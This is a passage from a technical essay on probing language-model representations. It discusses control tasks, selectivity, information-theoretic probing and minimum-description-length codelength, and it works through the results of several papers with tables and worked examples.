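The natural reply to this objection is that it matters whether BERT or the probe did the memorizing. A researcher who studies BERT wants to know if BERT has memorized that "the" is a determiner, but if the probe memorized it from the labels, that is a fact about the probe. If BERT's vectors for "the", "a" and "this" share a feature because all three are determiners, a probe with little capacity to memorize can still learn that feature. Such a probe would miss a property that BERT stores separately for each word, with nothing in common between the vectors, so the objection has some force for irregular facts about words.

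Hewitt and Liang noticed that the MLP probe often tagged singular names such as "Operations" as plural, and took this as a possible sign that a less selective probe is less faithful. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP made fewer mistakes overall, so the linear probe gives the more misleading picture of what ELMo encodes. If an MLP does no better with ELMo's second layer than with simpler vectors, they would try a stronger probe. To them, the linear probe's results show only that the information may be easier to extract from ELMo, though that is a substantial finding for someone who wants to know what a representation makes accessible.

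### The representation's share in the control score

Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as learnable only by the probe itself. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran into trouble with this idea when they tried to do without a separate probe. They left the weights of GPT-2, a language model, unchanged and trained only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens, which went before the text and led GPT-2 to produce the tag as its next token. They compared this with ordinary probes, both on GPT-2 and on a copy whose weights they had reset to random values. The percentages were:

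| Method | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, control tags | Reset copy, real tags | Reset copy, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

On GPT-2, prompting has a selectivity of 19.8, the lowest of the three probes, which suggests that it learns the most by itself. But on the reset copy of GPT-2, prompting learned almost nothing, scoring close to the 12.6 it would get by always choosing the most common tag. These results contradict each other if control accuracy measures only what the probe learns by itself.

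Control accuracy depends on the base model as well as the probe. In the control columns, the MLP probe's accuracy fell from 69.6 to 45.7 per cent when only the base model changed. To memorize a tag for each word, a probe must tell the words apart, and some representations make this easier than others. In GPT-2, training made it easier. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the untrained network had the highest control score, but its input was ELMo's trained word vectors.

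(The linear probe in this experiment read only GPT-2's last layer, while the MLP read a learned mixture of layers. Some of the difference between their control scores may therefore also come from the representation.)

Hewitt and Liang already relied on this dependence when they compared layers, because they attributed the second layer's lower control score to its weaker information about word identity. Only the probe can learn which tag goes with which word, but it needs the representation to recognize the word. Selectivity, like accuracy, therefore depends on both the probe and the representation.

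This makes selectivity more useful for comparing two probes on one representation than for comparing representations. Two layers might represent parts of speech equally well, but one might preserve word identity more clearly. Probes on that layer will have higher control accuracy and therefore lower selectivity.

Some work still attributes the control score to the probe alone. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) replaces accuracy with cross-entropy, which depends on how much probability the probe gives to the correct labels. It derives an error term for the control-task method that is small when the probe fits the real and control tasks about equally well. The derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. This assumption fails for word-level labels, because the representation largely identifies the word, and the word determines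 the label. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), which probes vision-language models, likewise attributes any above-chance control accuracy to the probe's capacity.

### When nothing repeats

Word-level control tasks work because most words in a test sentence also occurred in training. Whole sentences rarely repeat, so if a researcher gives each sentence its own random label, the labels a probe memorizes in training won't help it label new sentences at test time.

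Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, attached random labels to pairs and triples of words as well as to single words. They trained linear probes for 12 properties on two Pythia language models, with results from 19 points in the models' training. For part of speech, they gave each word type a random label, as Hewitt and Liang had. For properties of word pairs and triples, such as how often one word follows another, they gave each distinct pair or triple its own label. A control probe cannot have memorized labels for combinations missing from its training data, and new text may contain many such combinations. Wang and colleagues scored these probes with R², which is negative when predictions are worse than always guessing the average. If a control score fell below zero, selectivity would exceed the real score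 and would no longer measure memorization.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that word-level control tasks don't suit its subject, character counting, because a probe can't determine the answer from a token's identity alone. It relies on a very simple linear probe instead.

Other recent papers shuffle the labels across examples, which removes the structure that made Hewitt and Liang's method work. Suppose there are three equally common labels and each test example gets one at random. Any answer then has a one-in-three chance of being right. Memorizing training examples doesn't help, so every probe's control score is close to a third, and selectivity is just accuracy minus a constant. If Hewitt and Liang had used such labels, their linear and MLP probes would both have scored at chance on the control task, and the MLP would have come out 0.1 points more selective than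 the linear probe instead of 21.5 points less.

The results in *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) follow this pattern. Its probes sort the evidence given to a language model into three classes, with accuracies between 0.69 and 0.91 across 13 models. After shuffling, accuracy was between 0.326 and 0.341 for all 13, which range from 90 million to 32 billion parameters. A probe large enough to separate any arbitrary classes in its training data would also have scored about a third on new examples after shuffling. The difference in accuracy therefore does not establish the paper's conclusion that the classifier is not "simply separating arbitrary classes".

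*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles only the training labels and keeps the real test labels. The probe learns a rule that isn't systematically related to the right answers, so this control again doesn't reveal the probe's capacity. The paper presents it only as a check that labels and representations are associated at all, and adds other controls, including a classifier given only the text.

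Random labels can still show what score guessing would produce when this isn't obvious. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used MLP probes to try to recover an object's colour from the activations of six language models. An answer counted as right if it was among the probe's ten best guesses, but there were only about eight colours, so guessing alone could score well. All six probes scored at least 0.82. For one Llama model, the score was 0.824 with real labels and 0.882 with control labels. The control probe also did at least as well for the other five models, so the paper rejected all six results.

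Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, also shuffles labels while preserving some structure. The base models read strings of symbols and track something, such as the number of open brackets. Jiang swapped whole sequences of labels between strings, so each position kept its usual mixture of labels. For bracket depth, the control probes scored about 0.24, while random guessing among 11 depths would give 0.09. The control probes can beat chance by this much using only the position in the string. Probes with the real labels reached 1.000, so position explains little of their success. Jiang calls this a selectivity test after Hewitt and Liang, but it doesn't measure how much the probe could memorize about individual strings.

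The two kinds of random label are easy to confuse. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, puts control-task baselines first in its list of standards for probing research. It defines a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs", but leaves out the rule that each word keeps its label. Someone who followed this definition literally would shuffle labels across examples and find that every probe passes.

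Barez and colleagues also write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Hewitt and Liang made the narrower claim that selectivity puts a probe's accuracy in context with its capacity to memorize from word types. An MLP with two hidden units can compute XOR from two stored activations, but would have great trouble memorizing tags for thousands of words. It could therefore be highly selective even though the probe, not the model, computes the XOR. A selective probe can also rely on neighbouring words or on some correlate of the label.

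### Random labels for positions in a chain of thought

Hewitt and Liang's idea extends to other settings if the random label is attached to whatever does repeat between training and test. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* tested its linear probes this way, although it described them as too simple to learn the task themselves. A chain of thought is the text in which a language model works through a problem before answering. The researchers copied the activations at each token of the chain into a second run, in which the model had to answer at once. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. The probe had to predict this label from the activations.

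Every chain in the test data was new to the probe, but positions such as the tenth token occur in nearly every chain. Earlier positions also recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do fairly well by working out the position and predicting its usual rate of success. The researchers built two controls around this possibility:

- **Origin control:** every position gets one random label, which it keeps in all chains. The probe has to recognize the position and recall its label, just as Hewitt and Liang's probes had to recognize a word.
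- **Within-position control:** the real labels at each position are shuffled among the chains. Each position keeps its true success rate, but its label no longer depends on the chain.

They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random recovering example than to a random failed one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the averages over 25 reasoning tasks:

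| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that the probes could memorize labels for positions to some extent. The within-position control shows that each position's actual success rate helps a probe very little. The real probe beat this control in all 50 combinations of model and task, though only by 0.042 for Qwen on causal judgement questions, where the real probe was hardly better than guessing.

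The researchers also tested each probe on tasks other than the one it was trained on. They used only the within-position control for this test, because one task's random position labels have no connection with another's. The control probes scored 0.518 for LLaMA and 0.507 for Qwen, compared with 0.663 and 0.630 for the real probes.

Position is therefore a poor explanation for these probes' success, but question difficulty could still explain it. Activations from an easy question may recover the answer at many positions. A probe that had only learned to recognize easy questions could beat both controls, because neither preserves each question's success rate. Shuffling the labels among positions within each chain would preserve that rate and show how much of the score such a probe could reach.

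## Whether learning the task differs from reading the representation

Hewitt and Liang assume that a probe can score well either by reading the property from the representation or by learning the task from its labels, and they use control tasks to ask which one explains a high score. Pimentel and colleagues reply that this is a false choice. They define probing as measuring how much information a representation carries about a property, so a probe that has learned the task well has measured that information well.

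### Probing as an estimate of mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a property *T*, written H(*T*), is the average of log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability of the value that turns up. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and 16 equally common tags would have 4 bits. The 16 tags in Pimentel and colleagues' English data have 3.61 bits, because some are more common than others. H(*T*|*R*) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the representation *R*. The mutual information is the difference:

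I(*T*;*R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T*|*R*)

Nobody can calculate this directly, because nobody knows the true probability *p* of each tag given each vector. A probe provides an estimate *q* of that probability, which leads to a bound in four steps:

1. Measure the probe's cross-entropy H_q(*T*|*R*), the average of log₂(1/*q*) for the correct tags in new text.
2. Split each term: log₂(1/*q*) = log₂(1/*p*) + log₂(*p*/*q*). The first part averages to H(*T*|*R*). The average of the second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones.
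3. KL is never negative, and is zero only if the probe's probabilities are exactly right. So H_q(*T*|*R*) is at least as large as H(*T*|*R*).
4. Subtract both from H(*T*), which reverses the inequality: I(*T*;*R*) ≥ H(*T*) − H_q(*T*|*R*).

Suppose that nouns and verbs are equally common, so that H(*T*) is 1 bit, and that the representation has only two possible values. One value occurs with a noun three times out of four, and the other occurs with a verb equally often. The mutual information is then 0.19 bits. A probe that gives its answer a probability of 75 per cent yields an estimate of 0.19. A probe that is 90 per cent sure yields 0.06, and one that is 97 per cent sure yields −0.30. All three have the same accuracy, and no probe's estimate can exceed 0.19 except by luck on a small test set.

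Since every probe gives an underestimate, the best estimate comes from the probe with the lowest cross-entropy. A probe's size matters only if it leads the probe to memorize its training examples and so do badly on new text. Pimentel and colleagues therefore reject the usual advice to prefer simple probes. For each estimate, they trained 50 networks with different settings and kept the one that did best on separate validation data.

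This is also why they call Hewitt and Liang's question a false dichotomy. A probe can only learn to predict tags from vectors if the vectors carry information about the tags, so learning the task and finding the information are the same thing. A footnote adds that this assumes Hewitt and Liang meant "or" to exclude "both". The argument is correct for the claim that information is present. But mutual information doesn't measure how much computation is needed to get from the vector to the tag, which is what worried Hewitt and Liang.

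### Why the sentence already contains everything

Under this definition, BERT's vectors can't carry more information about the tags than the sentence *S* does. BERT computes the vectors from *S* alone, and by a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, processing data can't add information about anything.

Pimentel and colleagues then assume that no two inputs share a vector: a different sentence, or a different position in the same sentence, always gives a different one. Under this assumption, someone with unlimited computing power could work back from BERT's vectors to the sentence. Recovering the sentence is also a form of processing, so the inequality applies a second time:

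I(*T*;*S*) ≥ I(*T*;BERT(*S*)) ≥ I(*T*;*S*)

The first and last quantities are the same, so all three are equal. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does. If we accept the assumption, we know this before training a probe. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, on their definition, looking for syntax in BERT's vectors is "nonsensical".

They defend the assumption that no two sentences share a vector by counting. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so they consider a collision infinitely unlikely. Counting alone doesn't rule out collisions, because BERT computes its vectors rather than drawing them at random, and a badly designed network could give every sentence the same vector. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved much of what was missing for decoder-only transformers, provided that their activation functions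 are smooth and their weights aren't rounded. The proof doesn't cover BERT, because BERT reads context on both sides.

The assumption is false for many single vectors in decoder-only models. These models process text from left to right, so a word's vector can't depend on later words. For example, "man" has the same vector in "The old man slept" and "The old man the boats", although it is a noun in the first and a verb in the second. The theorem still holds for all of a sentence's vectors taken together, since the last vector alone identifies the text.

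Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the theorem but conclude that mutual information is the wrong thing for a probe to estimate. Pimentel and colleagues had concluded that probing makes little sense. Suppose someone gave every possible sentence its own whole number. The number would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation of the sentence, but BERT's representation is clearly more useful. Hewitt and colleagues' conclusion seems better, since a measure that can't distinguish BERT from a numbered list of sentences can't show what BERT has learned.

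### Control functions and information gain

Pimentel and colleagues agree that a probe's result needs something to compare it with. Where a control task changes the labels, their control function changes the representation. It first maps BERT's vector to the word type, which is possible in principle if no two inputs share a vector, and then looks up a fixed vector for that word. Everything about the context is lost. The gain is the information lost along with it:

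gain = I(*T*;*R*) − I(*T*;*c*(*R*))

where *c* is the control function. In practice nobody has to work back from BERT's vector to the word, because the word is there in the text. A researcher trains one probe on BERT's vectors and another on the fixed word vectors, and subtracts the first cross-entropy from the second. As Hewitt and colleagues point out, this is the same procedure as the familiar comparison with a baseline representation.

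With perfect probes, the gain would be I(*T*;*S*|*W*), the information that the sentence adds about the tag once the word *W* is known. BERT does not appear in this formula, and any other base model that keeps its vectors distinct would give the same gain. The gain would be large in a language where many words can be either nouns or verbs, and small in a language where few can. This is why Pimentel and colleagues write that a perfect probe "provides insights about language and not about the actual representations".

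Real probes are imperfect, and the estimated gain is no longer a lower bound. It is a difference between two estimates, each with its own KL error, and can be too high or too low. Pimentel and colleagues estimated it for multilingual BERT in eleven languages. One control used fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from the pieces of its spelling. The other used one-hot vectors, which only identify the word. They also tested dependency labels, which name the grammatical link between a word and its parent, such as subject or object. The gains below are percentages of H(*T*), the total uncertainty about the tag or label:

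| Language | Part of speech, over fastText | Part of speech, over one-hot | Dependency label, over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | −2.0 | 14.0 | 3.1 |
| Czech | 0.5 | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| English | 4.4 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| Finnish | −2.0 | 17.1 | 2.2 |
| Indonesian | −0.8 | 8.0 | 8.6 |
| Korean | 8.8 | 27.0 | 8.7 |
| Marathi | 4.4 | 23.2 | 6.5 |
| Tamil | −3.5 | 31.4 | 1.6 |
| Telugu | −0.1 | 18.6 | 6.2 |
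| Turkish | −4.2 | 17.1 | 1.2 |
| Urdu | 2.8 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

For part of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues take this to mean that most words are not very ambiguous, which makes part of speech a poor test of what a model encodes about context. For dependency labels, BERT beat fastText in every language, but by at most 12.2 per cent.

That figure understates BERT's contribution. For English dependency labels, the total uncertainty is 4.48 bits. The fastText probe left 1.00 bit unexplained and the BERT probe left 0.45, so BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that fastText left.

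The negative gains can't be the true values. BERT's vectors also identify the word, so they can't carry less information than a fixed vector for it. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative gains to limited training data, which left the BERT probes further from the true probabilities than the fastText probes were.

The two part-of-speech columns also differ, although in theory they should match because both kinds of fixed vector identify the word and so carry the same information. In Tamil the estimates are −3.5 and 31.4 per cent. A probe cannot use the one-hot vector of a word that was missing from the training data, but fastText gives such a word a vector similar to those of words with similar spelling. The estimates therefore depend heavily on how easily a probe can learn from each kind of vector, which the definition was supposed to exclude. Pimentel and colleagues recognize the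 problem and recommend that future work find a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

### An attempt to restore the distinction

In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz use the same mathematics to defend Hewitt and Liang's question. They rearrange the terms of the bound into an equation for the probe's cross-entropy:

H_q(*T*|*R*) = H(*T*) − I(*T*;*R*) + KL

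H(*T*) is fixed by the task, so a probe can have a low cross-entropy for two reasons. The mutual information may be high, meaning the representation contains a lot of information about the property, or the KL may be low, which Zhu and Rudzicz interpret as the probe learning the task. They conclude that the two possibilities Hewitt and Liang described are different.

The equation is correct, but it's doubtful that KL measures what the probe did by itself. Consider the earlier example of exclusive or, where the label is "*a* or *b* but not both" and the four cases are equally common. Suppose that one base model stores only *a* and *b*, while another also stores the answer as a third activation. Ideal probes would have these values, in bits:

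| Base model stores | Probe | H(*T*) | I(*T*;*R*) | KL | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | linear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *a* and *b* | MLP | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *a*, *b* and the answer | linear | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

(With only *a* and *b*, a linear probe can get three of the four cases right, but its cross-entropy is lowest when it gives both answers a probability of one half every time.)

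The second and third rows are identical in every measured quantity. In the second row the probe computed the answer from *a* and *b*, and in the third it read an answer the base model had already computed. A low KL means that the probe's probabilities are close to the true ones, however it got them.

The first and third rows have the same kind of probe, and KL falls from 1 to 0 because the base model changed. So a low KL can be due to the representation. If Pimentel and colleagues' theorem holds, the mutual information is the same for every base model that keeps its inputs distinct, so any difference between two such models in cross-entropy on the same task must come from KL. The term that Zhu and Rudzicz assign to the probe would then contain everything that distinguishes a good representation from a bad one.

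KL also can't be measured in practice, because that requires knowing the true probabilities. Zhu and Rudzicz therefore recommend choosing a probe by either selectivity or gain, and argue that the two are equivalent. When measured in cross-entropy, each has an error equal to the difference between two KL terms, apart from a constant. However, the derivation for selectivity fails for word-level control labels.

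They also compared the two criteria on more than 10,000 combinations of probe settings, using multilingual BERT and part-of-speech tags in three languages. If two criteria rank the probes identically, their rank correlation is 1, and if the rankings are unrelated it is about 0. The results were as follows:

| Criteria compared | English | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity (accuracy) and gain (cross-entropy) | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
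| Selectivity by accuracy and by cross-entropy | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gain by accuracy and by cross-entropy | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Zhu and Rudzicz write that the two criteria "highly agree", because the correlations in the first row are similar to those in the other two, which they regard as very strong baselines. But all of these correlations are weak, so a researcher who picked the most selective probe would learn almost nothing about which probe had the highest gain. The second and third rows show that even a single criterion ranks probes quite differently when it is measured in cross-entropy instead of accuracy. This may be because overconfidence raises cross-entropy without affecting accuracy, as in the noun and verb example.

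The experiment offers some evidence that the two criteria agree on broad trends. By both criteria, stopping training very early made probes worse, a small weight decay helped, and the best probes were fairly small but not always the smallest. Agreement on broad trends is much weaker than equivalence, but Belinkov reports in his review that the criteria are "almost equivalent, both theoretically and empirically".

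### From how much information to how accessible it is

Both sides can accept that the information is nearly always present. A probe isn't needed to establish this, and recent work often starts from it. *Before the Choice* (2026), which proposes a way to study how language models represent future events, studies how the model organizes and uses the information in the input, and doesn't look for information in the hidden states beyond that. Its definition of what it is looking for includes a comparison with what can be reconstructed from the input.

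Pimentel soon turned to the open question of how accessible the information is. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) agrees that choosing probes only for accuracy is no different from ordinary research on building better taggers. Choosing them only for simplicity also fails. The simplest probes do best on one-hot vectors, because a word's identity is the best single clue to its tag and one-hot vectors encode it most directly. The paper recommends comparing representations across a range of probes, from the simplest to the most accurate.

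Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, trace the trouble to an assumption built into mutual information, that whoever receives the vectors already knows the true probabilities. A probe has to learn them from a limited number of examples. They therefore define a quantity that depends on the number of labelled examples, *N*:

Bayesian information = H_N(*T*) − H_N(*T*|*R*)

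Both terms are cross-entropies for a learner that has seen *N* examples. The learner predicts the tag without the representation in the first term and with it in the second. With no examples, the Bayesian information is zero because the learner doesn't yet know how the vectors relate to the tags. With unlimited examples, it approaches the ordinary mutual information if the learner is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. In between, the data-processing inequality no longer applies, so a base model can increase the Bayesian information by putting the text into a form that is easier to learn from.

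They measured this in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, with training sets ranging from a single example to the whole collection. For English part-of-speech tags, probes on random word vectors learned slowly but eventually came close to probes on fastText, as the theory predicts when both sets of vectors identify the word. Vectors from ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, made the English tags easiest to learn. For English dependency labels, BERT and its relatives gave negative information when there were few examples, because the probes overfitted and did worse than a learner without the vectors. FastText was already useful with that few examples.

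A learning curve makes the role of the labels explicit by showing how much information a probe extracts as it trains on more labeled examples. A probe may extract most of the available information from one base model's vectors after a hundred examples but need a hundred thousand for another's, even though both sets of vectors contain the same amount. The curve still depends on the probe as well as the vectors, so it doesn't isolate the base model's contribution.

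Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, treat a representation and a probe as a single model instead of trying to separate learning the task from reading the representation. They score the pair by the probability it gives to the correct labels, averaged over the weights the probe might have had before training. A very flexible probe scores poorly if a simpler one would do, because it spreads its probability over many possible labellings. They then compare representations, each with its best probe. For tasks about single words or grammatical links, the best probe usually had a hidden layer, except with random vectors. FastText beat BERT at predicting tense, while BERT was better for dependency labels in all six languages. The method gives a principled way to choose a probe, but a high score still measures the representation and probe together.

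Another option is to base the probe's limits on the model's own architecture. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, argue that to test what information a component can access, a probe should have the same form as that component. They built a probe that works like an attention head, the part of a transformer that determines how much each word's vector draws on the others, and trained it to predict a sentence's grammatical tree. They estimated the mutual information between an English sentence and its tree at 31.2 bits, a figure that, by their earlier theorem, is the same for every model. The probe could extract 28.0 of those bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, but far fewer from an untrained network. When they examined BERT's own attention heads, none produced weights that closely resembled a grammatical tree.

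## How easily a property can be read out

If a representation nearly always contains the information in its input, it is more useful to ask how easily a probe can extract that information. A property is easier to extract from one representation than from another if it can be predicted equally well with less computing time, a simpler probe or fewer labelled examples. The measures in this section differ in which of these they count.

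Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the idea with an encrypted document. The ciphertext has the same mutual information with the document's topic as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But an ordinary reader or classifier can identify the topic only from the plain text. Decryption makes that information usable without adding to it, and they think BERT is useful in the same way.

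*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of RSA, a cipher with a public key. Anyone can encrypt a guess with this key and check whether the result matches the ciphertext. The ciphertext therefore determines the plaintext, although trying every possible message would take impossibly long.

### Codelength

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction in bits. They imagine that Alice has a set of representations and their labels, while Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of *p*, an ideal code sends that label in log₂(1/*p*) bits. This is almost zero when *p* is close to 1, and one bit when *p* is 1/2.

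Bob doesn't have the trained probe, however, because Alice needed the labels to train it, so she has to convey the probe too. The codelength is the total number of bits needed to convey the labels and the probe. A probe that memorizes a long list of answers doesn't shorten the code much, since Alice in effect has to send the list.

In the variational code, Alice sends Bob the probe's weights explicitly. They agree in advance on a prior, a probability distribution over those weights. Alice then sends each weight only as precisely as the labels require, so a weight whose exact value hardly matters takes few bits. Training minimizes the total number of bits needed for the weights and the labels. With the prior Voita and Titov chose, it also removes hidden units the probe doesn't need.

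The online code never sends a weight. It works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random starting weights, the training procedure and how to divide the labels into blocks.
2. Alice sends the first block without using a probe. With *K* possible labels, this costs log₂ *K* bits per label.
3. Both train a probe on the first block. They have the same data, starting weights and procedure, so their probes are identical.
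4. Alice encodes the second block with this probe, and Bob decodes it with his copy.
5. Both train again on everything sent so far, and Alice uses the new probe for the next block. They continue until Bob has all the labels.

Suppose a probe predicts 100 binary labels in blocks of 10, 30 and 60. With one representation, it learns quickly and gives the right label a probability of 0.9 from the second block on. With another, it gives the right label a probability of only 0.6 on the second block and reaches 0.9 on the third.

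| Block | Labels | Quick learning, bits | Slow learning, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Second | 30 | 4.6 | 22.1 |
| Third | 60 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Total | 100 | 23.7 | 41.2 |

Both probes end up equally accurate, so their final accuracy would not distinguish the two representations. The codelengths differ because one probe needed more labels to reach that accuracy. Pimentel and Cotterell measure the learner's cross-entropy after a given number of examples, while the online code adds up the cross-entropies along the whole learning curve.

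If Bob had the final probe from the start, encoding all 100 labels would take 15.2 bits. Voita and Titov interpret the remainder of the online code, 8.5 bits with quick learning and 26.0 with slow learning, as the bits needed to describe the probe. For years this interpretation was plausible but unproven. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proved that the remainder is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, for someone who knows the inputs and what weights the training procedure tends to produce.

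### Real and random tags on ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment, using an MLP probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives accuracy in per cent and codelength in kilobits. The labels would take about 5,100 kilobits to encode without a probe.

| ELMo layer | Task | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word layer | real tags | 93.7 | 163 | 173 |
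| Word layer | control tags | 96.3 | 267 | 302 |
| First layer | real tags | 97.5 | 85 | 96 |
| First layer | control tags | 91.9 | 470 | 515 |
| Second layer | real tags | 97.3 | 103 | 115 |
| Second layer | control tags | 89.4 | 612 | 717 |

On the word layer, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags need a much longer code. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on this layer. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, all except the two with only 50 hidden units per layer, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

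They describe accuracy as wrong in those eight cases, which seems too strong. At this layer, a word has the same vector and the same control tag in every sentence, so a probe can get nearly all the control tags right by memorizing them. Real tags vary with the context, which the vector lacks. The accuracies correctly show which labels a trained probe can predict better. Codelength, unlike accuracy, shows that the probe had to learn a separate fact for each word to predict the control tags.

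With the variational code, the size of the probe also shows this. On the word layer, training kept 33 units in one hidden layer and 49 in the other for the real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for the control tags. Hewitt and Liang had to look for suitable probe sizes by hand.

Codelength was also steadier than accuracy. The first layer's accuracy was higher than the second's with one random seed (97.48 against 97.31 per cent) and lower with another (97.38 against 97.48), but their codelengths stayed well apart. Across the ten probe settings, the online code for real tags on the second layer varied only from 107 to 116 kilobits. For control tags it varied from 696 to 1,016, so the size of the probe still affects codelength considerably when the labels are arbitrary.

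The first layer has a shorter code than the second for real tags, but also for control tags, so its lead may again come from word identity. Codelength counts everything in the vector that helps. (Hewitt and colleagues later dealt with this by also giving the probe the plain word vector, a method they call conditional probing.)

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the word layer, using a different collection of text with 48 tags. These are the results for the first layer:

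| Network | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 97.8 | 209 | 192 |
| Random | 95.7 | 273 | 294 |

They argue that accuracy understates the difference between trained and random networks. Whether it does depends on whether one compares accuracies or error rates. The random network's error rate is 4.3 per cent, almost twice the trained network's 2.2 per cent, while its code is only 31 or 53 per cent longer, depending on the type of code.

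The two codes usually agree, but they gave opposite results for ELMo's second layer on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The online code was shorter for the trained network (55 kilobits, against 65 for the random one), while the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 kilobits, against 56.8 for the trained one).

### What a codelength depends on

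A codelength depends on how many labels Alice sends. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) tested this on the same ELMo part-of-speech task. With 461 labelled words, the word layer had the shortest code, and the first layer's was 14 per cent longer. With 474,838 words, the first layer had the shortest code, and the word layer's was three-quarters longer. A probe learns quickly from plain word vectors, but they lack the context it needs to do very well.

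Whitney and colleagues also give an extreme case. Suppose the label depends on whether an odd or even number of certain input bits are on. One representation is the correct label with occasional random errors, and the other is the raw input. With few examples, the noisy label is better because a probe can copy it immediately. With enough examples, the raw input is better because simple algebra recovers the exact rule from it, while a probe on the noisy label remains limited by the errors.

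They propose a measure called surplus description length, which counts only the bits above a chosen target loss. In the example with 100 labels, a target of 0.152 bits per label gives a surplus of 8.5 bits for quick learning and 26.0 bits for slow learning. If Alice sent a million more labels at that rate, the total codelength would keep growing but the surplus would stay the same.

With 461 labels, probes could not reach the target from any ELMo layer, so the method gave only lower bounds. With the full dataset, the surplus was 2,765 for the first layer and 7,070 for the second, while probes on the word layer still never reached the target. Probes on the first layer needed about 238,000 labels to reach it, half as many as those on the second. Researchers no longer have to worry about the dataset's size once it is large enough, but they must choose a target, and the result still depends on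 the probe and how they train it.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final model's actual test loss instead of a target. They want to know whether fine-tuning, the further training of a language model on a particular task, brings out a capability the model already had or teaches it a new one. This question is much like the attribution problem for probes. If fine-tuning needs only a few labels, the model may have learned from them only which of its existing abilities to apply.

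Donoway and colleagues prove that their measure has an expected value of zero on random labels, because nothing learned from those labels helps with the test. But they assume a fresh random label for each example. In Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, each word keeps the same tag in new sentences, so the measure would count a memorized list of tags as information that the model had absorbed. Donoway and colleagues also show that different training procedures give different values, which they consider appropriate because some procedures extract information more efficiently.

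The variational code also depends on the prior. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues point out that a researcher could choose a prior that makes almost any favoured probe look simple. The online code has no explicit prior, but the probe's design and training procedure have a similar effect because they determine which rules the probe learns quickly.

A more basic limitation is that some calculations take very few bits to describe. Suppose a property is the exclusive or (XOR) of two of BERT's 768 activations, each of which is either on or off. Alice could name the two activations in about 18 bits and the rule for combining them in at most 4. If BERT had computed the property itself and stored it in a single activation, she could name that activation in about 10 bits. An actual probe's code would be longer in both cases, but a difference of a dozen bits would be impossible to notice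 in a code of 85 kilobits. A short code therefore limits how much the probe can have memorized, but it doesn't show whether the probe did a simple calculation that the base model never did.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues start from the observer's limits. They choose a family of allowed probes, *V*, and define the usable information, or V-information, that a representation *R* provides about a property *T* as

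I_V(*R*→*T*) = H_V(*T*) − H_V(*T*|*R*)

H_V(*T*|*R*) is the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in the family can reach when it receives the representation. H_V(*T*) is the lowest that any probe in the family can reach without it. Usable information is the second quantity minus the first, and it is never negative because the family must include probes that ignore their input. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

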